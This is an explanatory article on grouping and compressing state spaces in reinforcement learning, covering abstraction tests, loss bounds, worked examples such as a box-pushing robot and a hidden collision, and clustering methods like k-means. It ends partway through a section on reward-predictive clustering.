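# Clustering and dimensionality reduction of state spaces in reinforcement learning: what they do for interpretability and where they mislead

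## What does it mean to reduce an agent's state space?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. A *state* is a description of the agent's situation at one moment, and the *state space* is the set of all states the agent could be in. For most useful tasks, that set is enormous. Researchers shrink it either by grouping similar states and treating each group as one state, or by describing every state with fewer numbers. This should help the agent learn faster and make it easier for people to understand. Reductions don't always provide both benefits, and much of the research pursues only faster learning.

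### A robot that pushes boxes

At IBM in 1991, Mahadevan and Connell built OBELIX, a small wheeled robot for pushing a cardboard box across a room. Each of its eight sonar sensors gave two yes/no readings, one for whether something was 9 to 18 inches away and one for whether something was 18 to 30 inches away. An infrared detector added a yes/no reading for contact at the front, and a gauge on the motor current added another for whether the robot was stuck. The robot's state was the list of these 18 readings.

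The robot has five *actions*. It can go forward, or turn left or right by 22 or 45 degrees. After each action it receives a *reward*, a number the designer fixed in advance. The reward is +1 for going forward with the box still against its front, −3 for losing the box and, to keep the example simple, 0 for anything else. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which has five parts: the states S, the actions A, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, the rewards R(s, a), and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Sensor readings seldom satisfy this assumption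 exactly, since two different corners of a room can produce the same 18 readings. Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, acknowledge that robotics can often find only an approximate notion of state. Many authors therefore call the raw readings an *observation* and keep the word "state" for the full situation behind them.

The agent tries to maximise its discounted total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ for the next, and so on. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected total if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy.

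Suppose the box has started to slip to the left. If the robot goes forward, it keeps contact for one more step and then loses the box permanently, so the value of going forward is 1 − 3γ. If it turns left, it gets no reward now but recentres the box and can keep pushing indefinitely, so the value of turning is γ + γ² + γ³ + …, or γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the values are −1.7 for going forward and 9 for turning, so the robot should turn. With γ = 0.1, they are 0.7 and about 0.11, so going forward has the higher value. Kober and colleagues call policies like this second one myopic.

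### Why state spaces explode

The simplest learning algorithms keep a table with an action value for every state-action pair, and update an entry each time the agent tries that pair. The table's size is a problem because each additional yes/no reading doubles the number of states. With 18 readings there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 states, and with five actions the table has 1,310,720 entries. A robot that took one action per second and never repeated a pair would need about fifteen days to try each pair once.

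Some of those combinations of readings may never occur. A worse problem than the table's size is that nothing the robot learns in one state carries over to another. For example, it may have learned to turn left when the box slips left and there is a wall to its right. If the wall is removed, one sonar reading changes, and the robot is in a state it has learned nothing about.

The mathematician Richard Bellman named this growth the *curse of dimensionality* in 1957. Kober and colleagues explain that if each number in a state can take ten levels, three numbers give 1,000 states and n numbers give 10ⁿ. Their example is a robot arm that bounces a ball on a racket. The arm has seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, and the ball has a position and a velocity in three dimensions, which makes 2 × (7 + 3) = 20 numbers. With ten levels each, which is coarse for a joint angle, these numbers give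 10²⁰ states.

Modern systems replace the table with a neural network, which can estimate values for states the agent has never visited. This only reduces the problem. Echchahed and Castro (2025) report in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents that learn directly from raw inputs such as camera pixels need more and more data as their environments grow more complex, and that even minor changes in the environment can disrupt them. A network is also harder to inspect than a table, where one can look up the row for a given state.

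### Grouping states and shortening their description

*State aggregation*, also called *state abstraction*, treats several states as one. Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists the two terms as equivalents from neighbouring fields. Abel (2022), in the doctoral thesis *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines the operation as a function φ that maps each original or *ground* state s to an *abstract* state φ(s), which represents a group of ground states. When an algorithm groups states by similarity, each group is usually called a *cluster*.

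For the box-pushing robot, a designer might choose five labels: stuck, box centred, box slipping left, box slipping right, and no contact. The table then needs 25 entries instead of 1.3 million, and what the robot learns in one state applies to every state with the same label, whether or not there is a wall to the right. But the robot can no longer act differently in two states that share a label, because its policy depends only on the label. If the designer had grouped "slipping left" with "slipping right", the robot could not learn which way to turn, however long it trained. There is a separate mathematical literature on how to tell safe groupings from damaging ones.

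Grouping also changes the model of the task, because an abstract state's transition probabilities have to come from its members. Abel's thesis defines the reward and transition probabilities of an abstract state as weighted averages of those of its ground states, with weights w(s) that add up to 1 within each group. Suppose the group "no contact" held only two states, one with a box just ahead and one with an empty floor. Going forward always makes contact in the first state and never in the second. With equal weights, the abstract model predicts contact half the time, which is true of neither state. The model is therefore inexact, though it can still lead to a good policy.

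*Dimensionality reduction* maps the many numbers that describe a state to a few coordinates instead of a label, and is loosely called a projection. Echchahed and Castro describe a learned encoder, usually a neural network, that turns the agent's inputs into a vector of d numbers. The space of these vectors is called a *latent space*. Principal component analysis, an older and simpler tool, finds the linear compression that lets one rebuild the original data with the least error.

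The labels that clustering produces have no order, so cluster 3 does not lie between clusters 2 and 4. Dimensionality reduction produces coordinates, and the distances between them let an agent respond slightly differently to slightly different situations. A space of three continuous coordinates is easier to search and plot than a space of twenty, but it still contains infinitely many states, so a person cannot go through it case by case as they could with five labels.

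A method can both shorten the description of a state and group states together. On the box-pushing task, Mahadevan and Connell used one algorithm that shortened the description from 18 yes-or-no answers to 9 by merging neighbouring sonar readings, so that a merged answer is yes if any of the originals was. In another algorithm, they sorted states into clusters. The shortening also groups states, because nine answers allow only 2⁹ = 512 combinations, each of which stands for an average of 512 of the 2¹⁸ ground states.

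Abel's thesis gives the example of a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. The agent's position has two coordinates, one across the hall and one along it, but only the coordinate along the hall matters for getting out. A function that drops the coordinate across the hall is a projection from two numbers to one. It is also an aggregation, because it merges all positions in the same row into one state. A hallway 5 squares wide and 20 long shrinks from 100 states to 20. Bertsekas performs the two operations in sequence, first computing a few informative features of each state, possibly with a neural network, and then grouping states by those features.

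### Faster learning is one goal and human understanding another

Authors often mention the two motives together. Lesort, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *State Representation Learning for Control*, write that a low-dimensional description of the state speeds up policy learning and is easier for people to interpret and use. Theoretical work on aggregation has mostly focused on the benefits to the agent. Abel (2019), in *A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning*, writes that a useful abstraction should support efficient decisions, preserve the quality of the solution, and be easy to construct. None of these criteria requires that people understand the abstraction, and Abel's later thesis describes explainability as important but outside its focus. A theorem from this tradition can therefore guarantee that a grouping loses little reward without showing that anyone could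 say what the groups are.

A state description can work well for a learning algorithm but be hard for a person to interpret. Replacing the hallway's two coordinates, x and y, with x + y and x − y loses no information, and a neural network could probably learn about as well from the new pair, but a person reading "x + y = 14" no longer knows how far the agent is from the exit. The reward does not favour the readable pair. Lesort and colleagues make the general point that many different representations can serve the same task. A description can also be easy to understand but useless for control. For example, "touching the box or not" is clear, but it leaves out which way the box is slipping.

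*Interpretability* is how well a person can understand and predict an agent from a description of it. *Fidelity* is how closely the description matches what the agent does. The box-pushing robot's complete policy table, with 262,144 rows, has perfect fidelity but almost no interpretability. The one-line summary "go forward while touching the box, otherwise turn" is easy to understand but may have lower fidelity. If the robot actually turns whenever the box slips, which happens on one step in ten, and every other step matches the summary, then the summary predicts the robot's choice 90 percent of the time.

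That figure is a poor measure of how well the summary would work as a controller. The missing tenth is where the robot saves the box, so a robot that ran on the summary would lose the box the first time it slipped. The percentage also depends on which states are counted. The summary would score 100% if it were tested only on steps where the box stays centred.

How much fidelity matters depends on when the simplification happens. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, distinguishes *intrinsic* explanations, where the policy is readable by design, from *post-hoc* ones, which researchers produce after training. With an intrinsic explanation, the agent acts directly on something readable, such as a short set of rules or a small decision tree, so the description matches its behaviour, though the agent may earn less reward. After training,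 researchers can instead keep an opaque policy and fit a simpler model to imitate it, a procedure called *distillation*. The agent performs as well as before, but the imitation may misdescribe its behaviour, and researchers have to measure how often. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that build a readable imitation of an opaque one.

Clustering and dimensionality reduction can be used in either approach, and neither technique is enough by itself to make an agent understandable. An agent that feeds eight latent coordinates into a large neural network still has an opaque policy, even though its state space is reduced. A person can trace every decision back to a rule such as "in cluster 3, turn left", but the rule explains very little unless they know what the states in cluster 3 have in common.

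### From grids to explanations

Researchers were reducing state spaces to make computation easier decades before they did so to explain agents' behavior. In the early 1970s operations researchers were trying to solve MDPs by dynamic programming, which computes each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. In *Discretizing Dynamic Programs*, Fox laid a finite grid over an infinite state space and looked for conditions under which the approximate solutions approach the true one as the grid gets finer. Ward Whitt extended a related procedure of Fox's in *Approximations of Dynamic Programs, II*, which puts upper and lower bounds on the true values. Dimitri Bertsekas and David Castañon published adaptive aggregation methods in 1989. In 1995 Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan applied aggregation to reinforcement learning with a "soft" version, where a state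 belongs to several groups with different probabilities. In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman brought five kinds of state abstraction under one framework. Deep neural networks, which from 2013 learned to play video games from the screen image, gave researchers latent spaces to study and policies that nobody could interpret. Explainable reinforcement learning developed in response. Saulières draws on twelve earlier surveys of that field, the oldest from 2020.

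## When is it harmless to treat different states as one?

Grouping states is harmless if an agent that sees only the groups can earn as much reward as one that can tell every state apart. Several tests guarantee this, and others guarantee that the loss of reward stays within a limit. Most of these tests compare the action values of the states in a group, which an agent doesn't know until it has largely solved the task.

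### The abstract task

An aggregation function φ and a set of weights w(s) turn the original MDP into a smaller one, the *abstract MDP*, which has the same actions and discount factor but has groups as its states. Written out for a group z, the weighted averages that define its rewards and transition probabilities are

R_φ(z, a) = Σ w(s) R(s, a), where the sum runs over the states s in z, and

P_φ(z′ | z, a) = Σ w(s) P(s′ | s, a), where the sum runs over the states s in z and s′ in z′.

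Solving the abstract MDP gives a policy with one action per group, and the agent follows this policy in the original task. The loss at a state s is V*(s) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected discounted total reward from s under this policy, and V*(s) is the highest that any policy can achieve from s. A grouping is harmless if the loss is zero at every state.

Grouping can also make the next state depend on the past. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026; manuscript finished in 2021) gives an example with five states. From state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. Action a then leads from 2a to state 3 with no reward, but from 2b to state 4 with a reward of 1. If 2a and 2b are grouped, the result of action a there depends on what the agent did a step earlier, so the grouped process is no longer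 Markov. The abstract MDP hides this dependence by averaging over 2a and 2b, and different weights give a different MDP.

An agent can still do well when merging states breaks the Markov property. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves bounds on the performance lost under some reductions that don't produce an MDP. But a reduction needs some such guarantee, and having a small number of groups doesn't provide one.

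### Five exact tests

In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman sorted the state groupings in earlier research into five kinds, according to what the states in a group must have in common. Their companion paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarises the consequences for planning, where the agent solves the abstract MDP directly, and for Q-learning, a standard table-based learning algorithm.

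| Test | What the states in a group share | Planning on the abstract MDP | Q-learning on the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal model | The reward for each action, and the probability of moving into each group | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Equal values under every policy | Every action value, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
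| Equal optimal values | Every action value, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Equal best action and value | The best action and its value | Optimal | May not converge, but the actions it ranks highest are optimal |
| Equal best action | The best action | Can be suboptimal | Can converge to a suboptimal policy |

The tests run from strictest to loosest. A grouping that passes one also passes all those below it, so the looser tests allow fewer and larger groups. (For this to hold, "every policy" has to mean every policy that treats the members of a group alike.)

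The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) notes that the equal-model test is also called *bisimulation*. The test compares the chances of reaching each group, not each state. In the hallway example, stepping forward from two squares in row 3 leads to two different squares, but both are in row 4. If each row is a group, the two squares in row 3 have equal models.

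States can have equal optimal values even when their rewards and transitions differ. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 9 now is worth the same as a reward of 10 one step later, so the same group can contain states where quite different things happen next. This doesn't harm the agent, but it may make the group harder for a person to describe.

A related approach matches different actions as well as different states. Ordinary grouping can't safely merge the box-pushing robot's "slipping left" and "slipping right" states. But they are mirror images, so they can share a group if "turn left" in one counts as the same action as "turn right" in the other. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, calls such a mapping between MDPs a *homomorphism* and uses it to exploit these symmetries.

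The equal-best-action test groups states in which the agent should do the same thing, but merging them can make it choose the wrong action in earlier states. Suppose a delivery robot is at a junction. Turning left gives no reward and leads to door A, while turning right gives a reward of 1 and leads to door B. Opening door A gives 10, opening door B gives 2, and the task then ends. The best action at both doors is to open them, so the test lets them merge. With γ = 0.9, the true value of turning left is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and that of turning right is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. In the abstract MDP with equal weights, both turns lead to the same group, which has a value of 6. Turning left then appears to be worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and turning right 1 + 5.4 = 6.4, so the robot turns right and loses 9 − 2.8 = 6.2 in discounted reward. Other weights wouldn't help, because both turns would still lead to the same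 group and only the right turn gives an immediate reward.

The robot's groups allow the best policy, which is to turn left and open the door, but the planning fails to find it. An algorithm that tried whole policies and compared their total rewards would choose correctly, and Walsh and colleagues note that such *policy search* may still work with this kind of grouping. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* lists the loss for this test as zero but repeats the theorem that the test can fail. These statements are consistent because zero is the loss of the best policy that the groups allow, which the agent may not find.

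### When states are only nearly equal

Two states in a realistic task seldom have exactly the same values. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) therefore relaxes the tests from equality to similarity. In its main result, two states s₁ and s₂ may share a group only if |Q*(s₁, a) − Q*(s₂, a)| ≤ ε for every action a, where Q* is the optimal action value and ε is a tolerance the designer chooses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss at every state is then at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². Setting ε to zero recovers the exact result, in which there is no loss.

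The proof has three steps, which are easiest to follow with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

1. *Values in the abstract MDP are close to the true ones.* Averaging numbers that are within ε of each other gives a result within ε of each of them. The abstract MDP does this at every step, so the errors build up. Abel and colleagues imagine an agent that spends its first T steps in the abstract MDP and then returns to the original task. For T = 1, the error is at most ε. Each extra step discounts the existing error by γ and adds a new error of ε, so the total is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε/(1 − γ), or 0.1.
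2. *The action that looks best is nearly the best.* The truly best action may look 0.1 worse than it is, and another action may look 0.1 better than it is. The agent can therefore choose an action whose true value is up to 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2, below the best.
3. *The agent can make this mistake at every step.* The 0.2 is the cost of one poor choice followed by perfect play. If the agent keeps following the group policy, the costs add up to 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9² × 0.2 + …, which equals 2ε/(1 − γ)², or 2.

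With γ = 0.9, an agent can earn at most 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so a guarantee that it loses at most 2 is useful. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the bound is 200, but an agent can earn at most 100, so the bound is uninformative. The bound is informative only if ε is below (1 − γ)/2, so an agent that plans further ahead needs more precise groups. This threshold is 0.05 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99.

Abel and colleagues proved a similar result for states with similar models. Here the rewards of two states in a group may differ by up to ε, and so may their probabilities of moving into each group. This is more practical in one respect, because an agent can estimate rewards and transitions by observing them, without knowing the best policy. But the bound is much weaker:

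loss ≤ 2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ)³, where |S| is the number of ground states.

The bound depends on the number of states because a difference of ε in the chance of reaching each group can add up over many groups, each of which might lead to a very different future. The proof uses the differences between models to bound the differences between action values, then applies the earlier result. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and 100 states, the bound is about 1,800, although the maximum possible is 10. For the bound to be informative, ε would have to be below about 0.00006 with 100 states, and below about 0.00000002 with the box-pushing robot's 262,144 states.

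They also studied two tests that compare states by the relative sizes of their action values. In principle, these tests could merge two states where the same actions are good but one state is worth more overall. However, the proofs assume that the totals used to calculate the relative sizes differ between the two states by at most a constant times ε. A small constant rules out many of these merges, but raising it weakens the bound.

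When states are grouped by similar rather than equal values, the groups can also depend on the order in which an algorithm considers the states. If three states have values of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 for some action and ε is 0.01, the middle state can join either of the others, but all three can't be together. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* cites a result by Even-Dar and Mansour that finding the smallest possible number of groups is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Dividing the range of values into fixed bins, and grouping the states whose values all fall in the same bins, removes the dependence on order. However, 0.509 and 0.511 may then end up in different bins although they are almost equal.

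### Compression and loss in five small tasks

Abel and colleagues tested the optimal-value version on five simulated tasks with γ = 0.95. They solved each task first, then went through its states in random order and merged those that passed the test for a given ε. They weighted all states in a group equally.

The best case was Upworld, a grid 10 squares high and 4 wide where the agent earns a reward at the top and can move up, left or right. The squares in each row have the same values, so the 40 states shrink to 10 groups at ε = 0 with no loss. A wider grid would still need only 10 groups. The opposite extreme was a task with 100 states and three actions, each of which leads at random to one of two states. No two states had identical values, so none merged at ε = 0. As ε rose, the number of groups and the reward both fell smoothly.

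The Taxi task, in which an agent picks up and delivers passengers, had 626 states. The number of groups barely changed until ε reached about 0.02. Between 0.02 and 0.025 it fell without any loss of reward, but beyond that the reward dropped sharply. Abel and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent being rewarded only for reaching a goal. Once a group hides something the agent needs to know to finish the job, the agent earns nothing. The random task has many policies that are almost as good as the best one, so losing some information matters less. In the other two tasks, the agent's behaviour stayed optimal on a ten-state chain as ε rose, and very nearly optimal on a grid with hidden mines.

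The losses were far below the theorem's bound. At γ = 0.95, the largest possible loss is 20. Taxi lost nothing at ε = 0.02, where the bound is 16. The bound reaches 20 at ε = 0.025 and guarantees nothing beyond that, yet Abel and colleagues show a grouping for Upworld with ε = 0.5, twenty times higher. So a grouping can work well without a useful guarantee, although these are tiny tasks and the experimenters knew the exact value of every action. An agent that had to estimate the values would also sometimes merge states by mistake.

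### How an average can hide a collision

Suppose a vehicle's controller groups 100 states into one cluster and visits them equally often. In 99 of them, driving forward gives a reward of 1. In the other, driving forward hits an obstacle and gives a reward of −50. Stopping gives a reward of 0 in every state. For simplicity, suppose also that the next state doesn't depend on the action, so action values differ only by the immediate reward.

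The cluster's average reward for driving forward is (99 − 50)/100 = 0.49. That is better than the 0 for stopping, so the agent drives forward everywhere and collides once every hundred steps on average. An agent that could distinguish the last state from the others would stop there and earn an average of 0.99.

A test of value similarity would rule out this cluster. The value of driving forward is 51 lower in the obstacle state than in the others, so the state can't be grouped with them unless ε is at least 51. Even the equal-best-action test would exclude it, because the best action there is to stop.

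Clustering by appearance offers no such protection. An obstacle might change only one of the box-pushing robot's 18 yes/no sensor readings, while two harmless states in different parts of the room might differ in five. An algorithm that counted differences would merge the obstacle state with the harmless state it resembles before it merged the two harmless states. Vereecken and colleagues caution that physical closeness is also a poor guide to which states call for similar behaviour. In their example, five squares of a grid form a U-shaped path. The two ends are two squares apart in a straight line, but the agent needs four steps to walk from one to the other.

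The agent's choice in the collision example also depends on how often it visits each state. If the obstacle state made up more than one in 51 visits, the cluster's average would be negative and the agent would stop everywhere, including in the 99 safe states. A cluster's average from training may therefore be wrong where obstacles are more common.

If the obstacle state made up only one visit in 1,000, the agent would earn 0.949 per step out of a possible 0.999. That 5 percent loss might seem acceptable to someone who didn't know it came entirely from collisions. The bounds of Abel and colleagues are more conservative than an average because they apply to every state separately. But they assume rewards between 0 and 1, and rescaling a range of −50 to 1 shrinks one point of reward to about 0.02. A seemingly strict tolerance of ε = 0.02 would therefore let states merge when their values differed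 by a whole point on the original scale.

### Policies that a grouping rules out

More training wouldn't prevent the collisions, because the cluster allows only one rule for all 100 states. Vereecken and colleagues prove that merging groups further can only remove policies available to the agent, possibly including the optimal one. They also show that one grouping can allow better results than another only if it separates two states that the other merges and the agent uses that distinction.

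After merging, there may be no single best policy. In the collision example with γ = 0.9, driving forward everywhere gives a higher total reward if the agent starts in one of the safe states, but stopping everywhere gives a higher one if it starts in the obstacle state. Choosing between these policies therefore requires deciding which starting states matter more. Some merging is harmless, however, as in the hallway.

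The loss from grouping states also depends on how the agent searches the remaining policies. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (Russo, 2020) compares two methods that use the same groups. *Approximate policy iteration* alternates between estimating the current policy's action values, averaged over each group, and switching to the actions with the highest estimates. A *policy gradient* method adjusts the policy directly, in small steps that increase the total reward. If action values within a group differ by at most ε, the policy gradient method's final policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), while policy iteration can lose an amount proportional to ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, policy gradient loses at most 2 out of a possible 100, and policy iteration can lose nearly 25 in the worst examples.

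Russo's demonstration has 200 states arranged in a row of 100 pairs, and the agent can't tell the two members of a pair apart. The agent can move one place along the row without penalty or take a penalty to stay where it is. One member of each pair makes the penalty for staying look smaller than it usually is. Policy iteration found an optimal policy on its second round, then got worse and ended up alternating between two bad policies. The policy gradient method reached an optimal policy and stayed there.

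Russo's ε is stricter than Abel and colleagues' because the values within a group must be similar under every policy that the groups allow, not just the optimal one. The two bounds therefore aren't directly comparable. Russo's result also requires every group to have some chance of containing the starting state, which is easier to arrange in a simulator than on a real road, and it doesn't account for errors from estimating with limited data.

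### Needing the solution first

The tests based on optimal values require knowing those values, and an agent that already knew them wouldn't need the groups. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that finding exact groups often means solving the task first, "thereby defeating the purpose of abstraction". They expect approximate groups to need less knowledge, but in their own experiments they solved every task before they merged any states. Jong and Stone write in their slides that "discovering structure is harder than learning policies", and note that the equal-model test requires the true model of the environment.

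Their answer is to find the groups in easy tasks and use them in hard ones. Walsh and colleagues developed this into a general procedure. It solves a sample of small tasks, applies one of the five tests to each, and identifies which features of the state the resulting groups depend on. In larger tasks, it keeps every feature that mattered in at least one small task and drops the rest. Walsh and colleagues call the effort of solving the small tasks "admittedly daunting", but it is worthwhile if many larger tasks can reuse the result.

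In their example grid, a state consists of the agent's x and y coordinates, a colour and a counter. The colour and the counter each have d possible values, so the number of states grows with d². The equal-optimal-values test drops only the counter, so the number of states grows with d. The test for equal best action and value also drops the colour, so the number of states no longer depends on d. The equal-best-action test keeps only the x coordinate, and planning with that alone produces a suboptimal policy.

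A grouping used for many tasks must meet stricter requirements. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) extends the approach of Abel and colleagues to a family of MDPs, and has to assume that grouped states have similar optimal values across the whole family. The guarantees of Walsh and colleagues depend on a large sample of small tasks, and they warn that the chosen features may not be enough for a rare task. For example, a sensor that matters only in an unusual kind of collision could look irrelevant in every sampled task, and the procedure would drop it.

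## How do algorithms choose which states to group?

An agent that does not yet know its action values has to group states using other information. The simplest algorithms compare the numbers that describe each state, such as positions or sensor readings. Others compare the rewards that follow from each state, or train a neural network to form groups while it learns the task. All of them leave some choices to the designer, often including the number of groups.

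### Similar position or appearance

*K-means* is a standard algorithm for grouping points by distance. The designer picks the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the states, often at random. It then repeats two steps until no state changes cluster:

1. Assign every state to the nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the average of the states in its cluster.

Suppose six states differ only in a robot's distance from a wall, which is 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 or 11 metres, and the two centres start at 1 and 2. In the first round, the state at 1 metre forms one cluster and the other five form the second, whose centre moves to 7. The states at 2 and 3 metres are now closer to the first centre, so they switch. The centres move to 2 and 10, and nothing changes after that. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between the states and their centres, so the algorithm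 always stops. But it may stop at a poor grouping, so researchers usually run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

The centres divide the whole state space, including states the agent has never visited, because any new state belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre. This division is a *Voronoi partition*, and the boundary between two neighbouring clusters lies halfway between their centres, here at 6 metres. Each centre can serve as its cluster's *prototype*, but an average of states may not be a possible state. For example, the average of two positions on either side of a wall could be inside the wall.

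Distances also depend on units. If a state includes a joint angle in degrees and a speed in metres per second, a difference of 10 degrees counts ten times as much as a difference of 1 metre per second. In radians, the same angle difference is only about 0.17, so the speed difference counts more. Designers therefore usually rescale the numbers first, and the scales they choose determine how much each variable affects the grouping.

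The total distance doesn't help choose k, because the best grouping with more clusters almost always has a smaller total. A common alternative is the *silhouette score*, which Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1987. For each state, let a be the average distance to the other members of its cluster and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The state's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), which ranges from −1 to 1. The designer picks the k with the highest average score. In the example, the state at 3 metres has a = 1.5 and b = 7, so it scores 0.79, and the average over all six states is 0.83. With three clusters, k-means splits one of the trios into a pair and a single state. The total squared distance falls from 4 to 2.5, but the average silhouette drops to 0.49. A high score means that the clusters are compact and well separated, but it doesn't show that the states in each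 cluster can safely be treated as one.

Rafati and Noelle (2018), in *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, applied k-means to a simulated grid of four rooms joined by doorways. The agent earns 10 for reaching a key and 40 for then reaching a lock, and loses 2 for bumping into a wall. The agent first moved at random for 100 episodes of up to 200 steps. The researchers set aside the rare experiences with large rewards and clustered the rest. With k = 4, each cluster covered roughly one room, with its centre near the middle. K-means had no information about the walls, but it could find the rooms because they are compact blocks of squares, so the halfway lines between the centres fall roughly along the walls.

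Rafati and Noelle chose four clusters because they already knew the layout. Six clusters split two of the rooms in half, and eight put three centres in one room, two in each of two others and one in the last. A high-level controller chose a cluster, the key or the lock as the agent's subgoal, and a low-level controller chose the moves from the agent's exact coordinates. The agent solved more than 90% of episodes early in training and all of them after about 40,000, with no significant difference between four, six and eight clusters.

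An ordinary agent with a matching neural network, trained for comparison, reached the key and then stayed near it. This does not show that clustering made the difference, because the first agent also had the key and the lock as explicit subgoals and earned internal rewards for reaching each subgoal. The state also did not include whether the agent was holding the key, which the high-level controller could track through its choice of subgoal but the ordinary agent could not.

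K-means also helped in a setting where the distance between states did not predict how similar their rewards were. *On the Unreasonable Efficiency of State Space Clustering in Personalization Tasks* (Dereventsov, Vatsavai and Webster, 2021) simulates problems like choosing which message to send to a customer. Each state is a list of 100 or 1,000 random numbers, and the agent chooses from the same number of actions. Its choice affects the immediate reward but not the next state. Randomly generated neural networks turn the state and the action into hidden features, and the reward depends on how well these match. The researchers sorted 100,000 states into 100 clusters and found that, within a cluster, closer states did not have more similar rewards.

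Dereventsov and colleagues trained three standard deep learning algorithms with and without k-means, for 100,000 steps each, on 12 combinations of problem size, reward complexity and network size. Clustering sped up learning and did not limit performance, although there was reason to expect harm. They suggest that conventional algorithms cannot capture such complicated rewards, and that clustering therefore removed only information the agents were not using.

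If that is right, the result depends on the agents being weak. With 1,000 actions and 100,000 steps, they could try each action only 100 times on average. An agent that trained for longer might learn to use the details that clustering discards. Mistakes also matter less in this task, because a bad choice never leads to a worse state.

### Belonging to several clusters at once

K-means puts the states at 5.9 and 6.1 metres in different clusters although they are nearly identical. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation*, avoid such sharp edges by letting a state s belong to each cluster x with a probability P(x | s). The agent stores action values only for the clusters, and computes a state's values as a weighted average:

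Q(s, a) = Σ P(x | s) Q(x, a), where the sum runs over the clusters.

Suppose the box-pushing robot has two clusters, "slipping left" and "centred". Turning left is worth 9 in the first and 4 in the second, while going forward is worth −1.7 in the first and 10 in the second. In a state that belongs 70% to "slipping left", turning left is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5 and going forward 1.81, so the robot turns. In a state that belongs 30% to "slipping left", turning left is worth 5.5 and going forward 6.49, so it goes forward. The values change gradually between these states, and the robot switches from going forward to turning left when the state belongs about 36% to "slipping left".

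To learn the cluster values, the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It draws a cluster x at random according to P(x | s) and a cluster y according to P(y | s′), and then updates one entry of its table:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α[r + γ max Q(y, a′) − Q(x, a)]

The maximum is over the next actions a′, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. If the robot turns left, receives no reward, and draws "slipping left" and then "centred", the target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. With α = 0.1, a current estimate of 5 rises to 5.4.

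Earlier proofs that this kind of learning settles down assumed a table with an entry for every state and a process with the Markov property, which grouping can destroy. Singh and colleagues proved that the cluster values still converge with probability one. Their conditions are that the membership probabilities stay fixed, and that the agent follows a fixed policy that keeps visiting every state and trying every action there. The values converge to the solution of

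Q(x, a) = Σ P(s | x) [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(y | s, a) max Q(y, a′)].

The first sum runs over states and the second over clusters, and P(s | x) is the probability that the agent is in state s when it draws cluster x. If each state belongs to only one cluster, these probabilities are the weights w(s) of the abstract MDP. The weights depend on the agent's behaviour, so a different exploration policy leads to different final values, which would not happen with a full table. The theorem guarantees that learning converges, but it does not limit how much reward the agent loses compared with the best policy.

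The designer has to supply the number of clusters and, in the basic version, all the membership probabilities. Singh and colleagues also tested a version that learns the probabilities. It alternates between estimating the cluster values and adjusting the memberships to bring each state's value closer to its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. On randomly generated chains of 20 states, this gap shrank during training and ended up smaller with more clusters. The chains involve no choice of action, so the experiment tested prediction, not control. The method also stores a number for every pair of state and cluster. With 20 states and two clusters, that is 40 numbers, while a table of the state values would need only 20.

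### Similar consequences

In *Reward-Predictive Clustering*, Lehnert, Frank and Littman (2022) group two states together if every sequence of actions leads to the same expected sequence of rewards from both. In their smallest example, an agent on a 4 × 4 grid earns a reward of 1 whenever it enters a square in the right-hand column. The row doesn't affect the rewards, so the 16 squares form four groups, one for each column.

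The algorithm finds such groups in a fixed set of recorded experience:

1. Put all states in one group.
2. Train a neural network to predict the immediate reward of each action, and separate states whose predictions differ by more than a tolerance.
3. For each state and action, estimate how often the agent will visit each of the current groups in future, counting later visits less. These discounted counts are the state's *successor features*. Separate states whose successor features differ by more than a second tolerance.
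4. Repeat step 3 until the groups stop changing.

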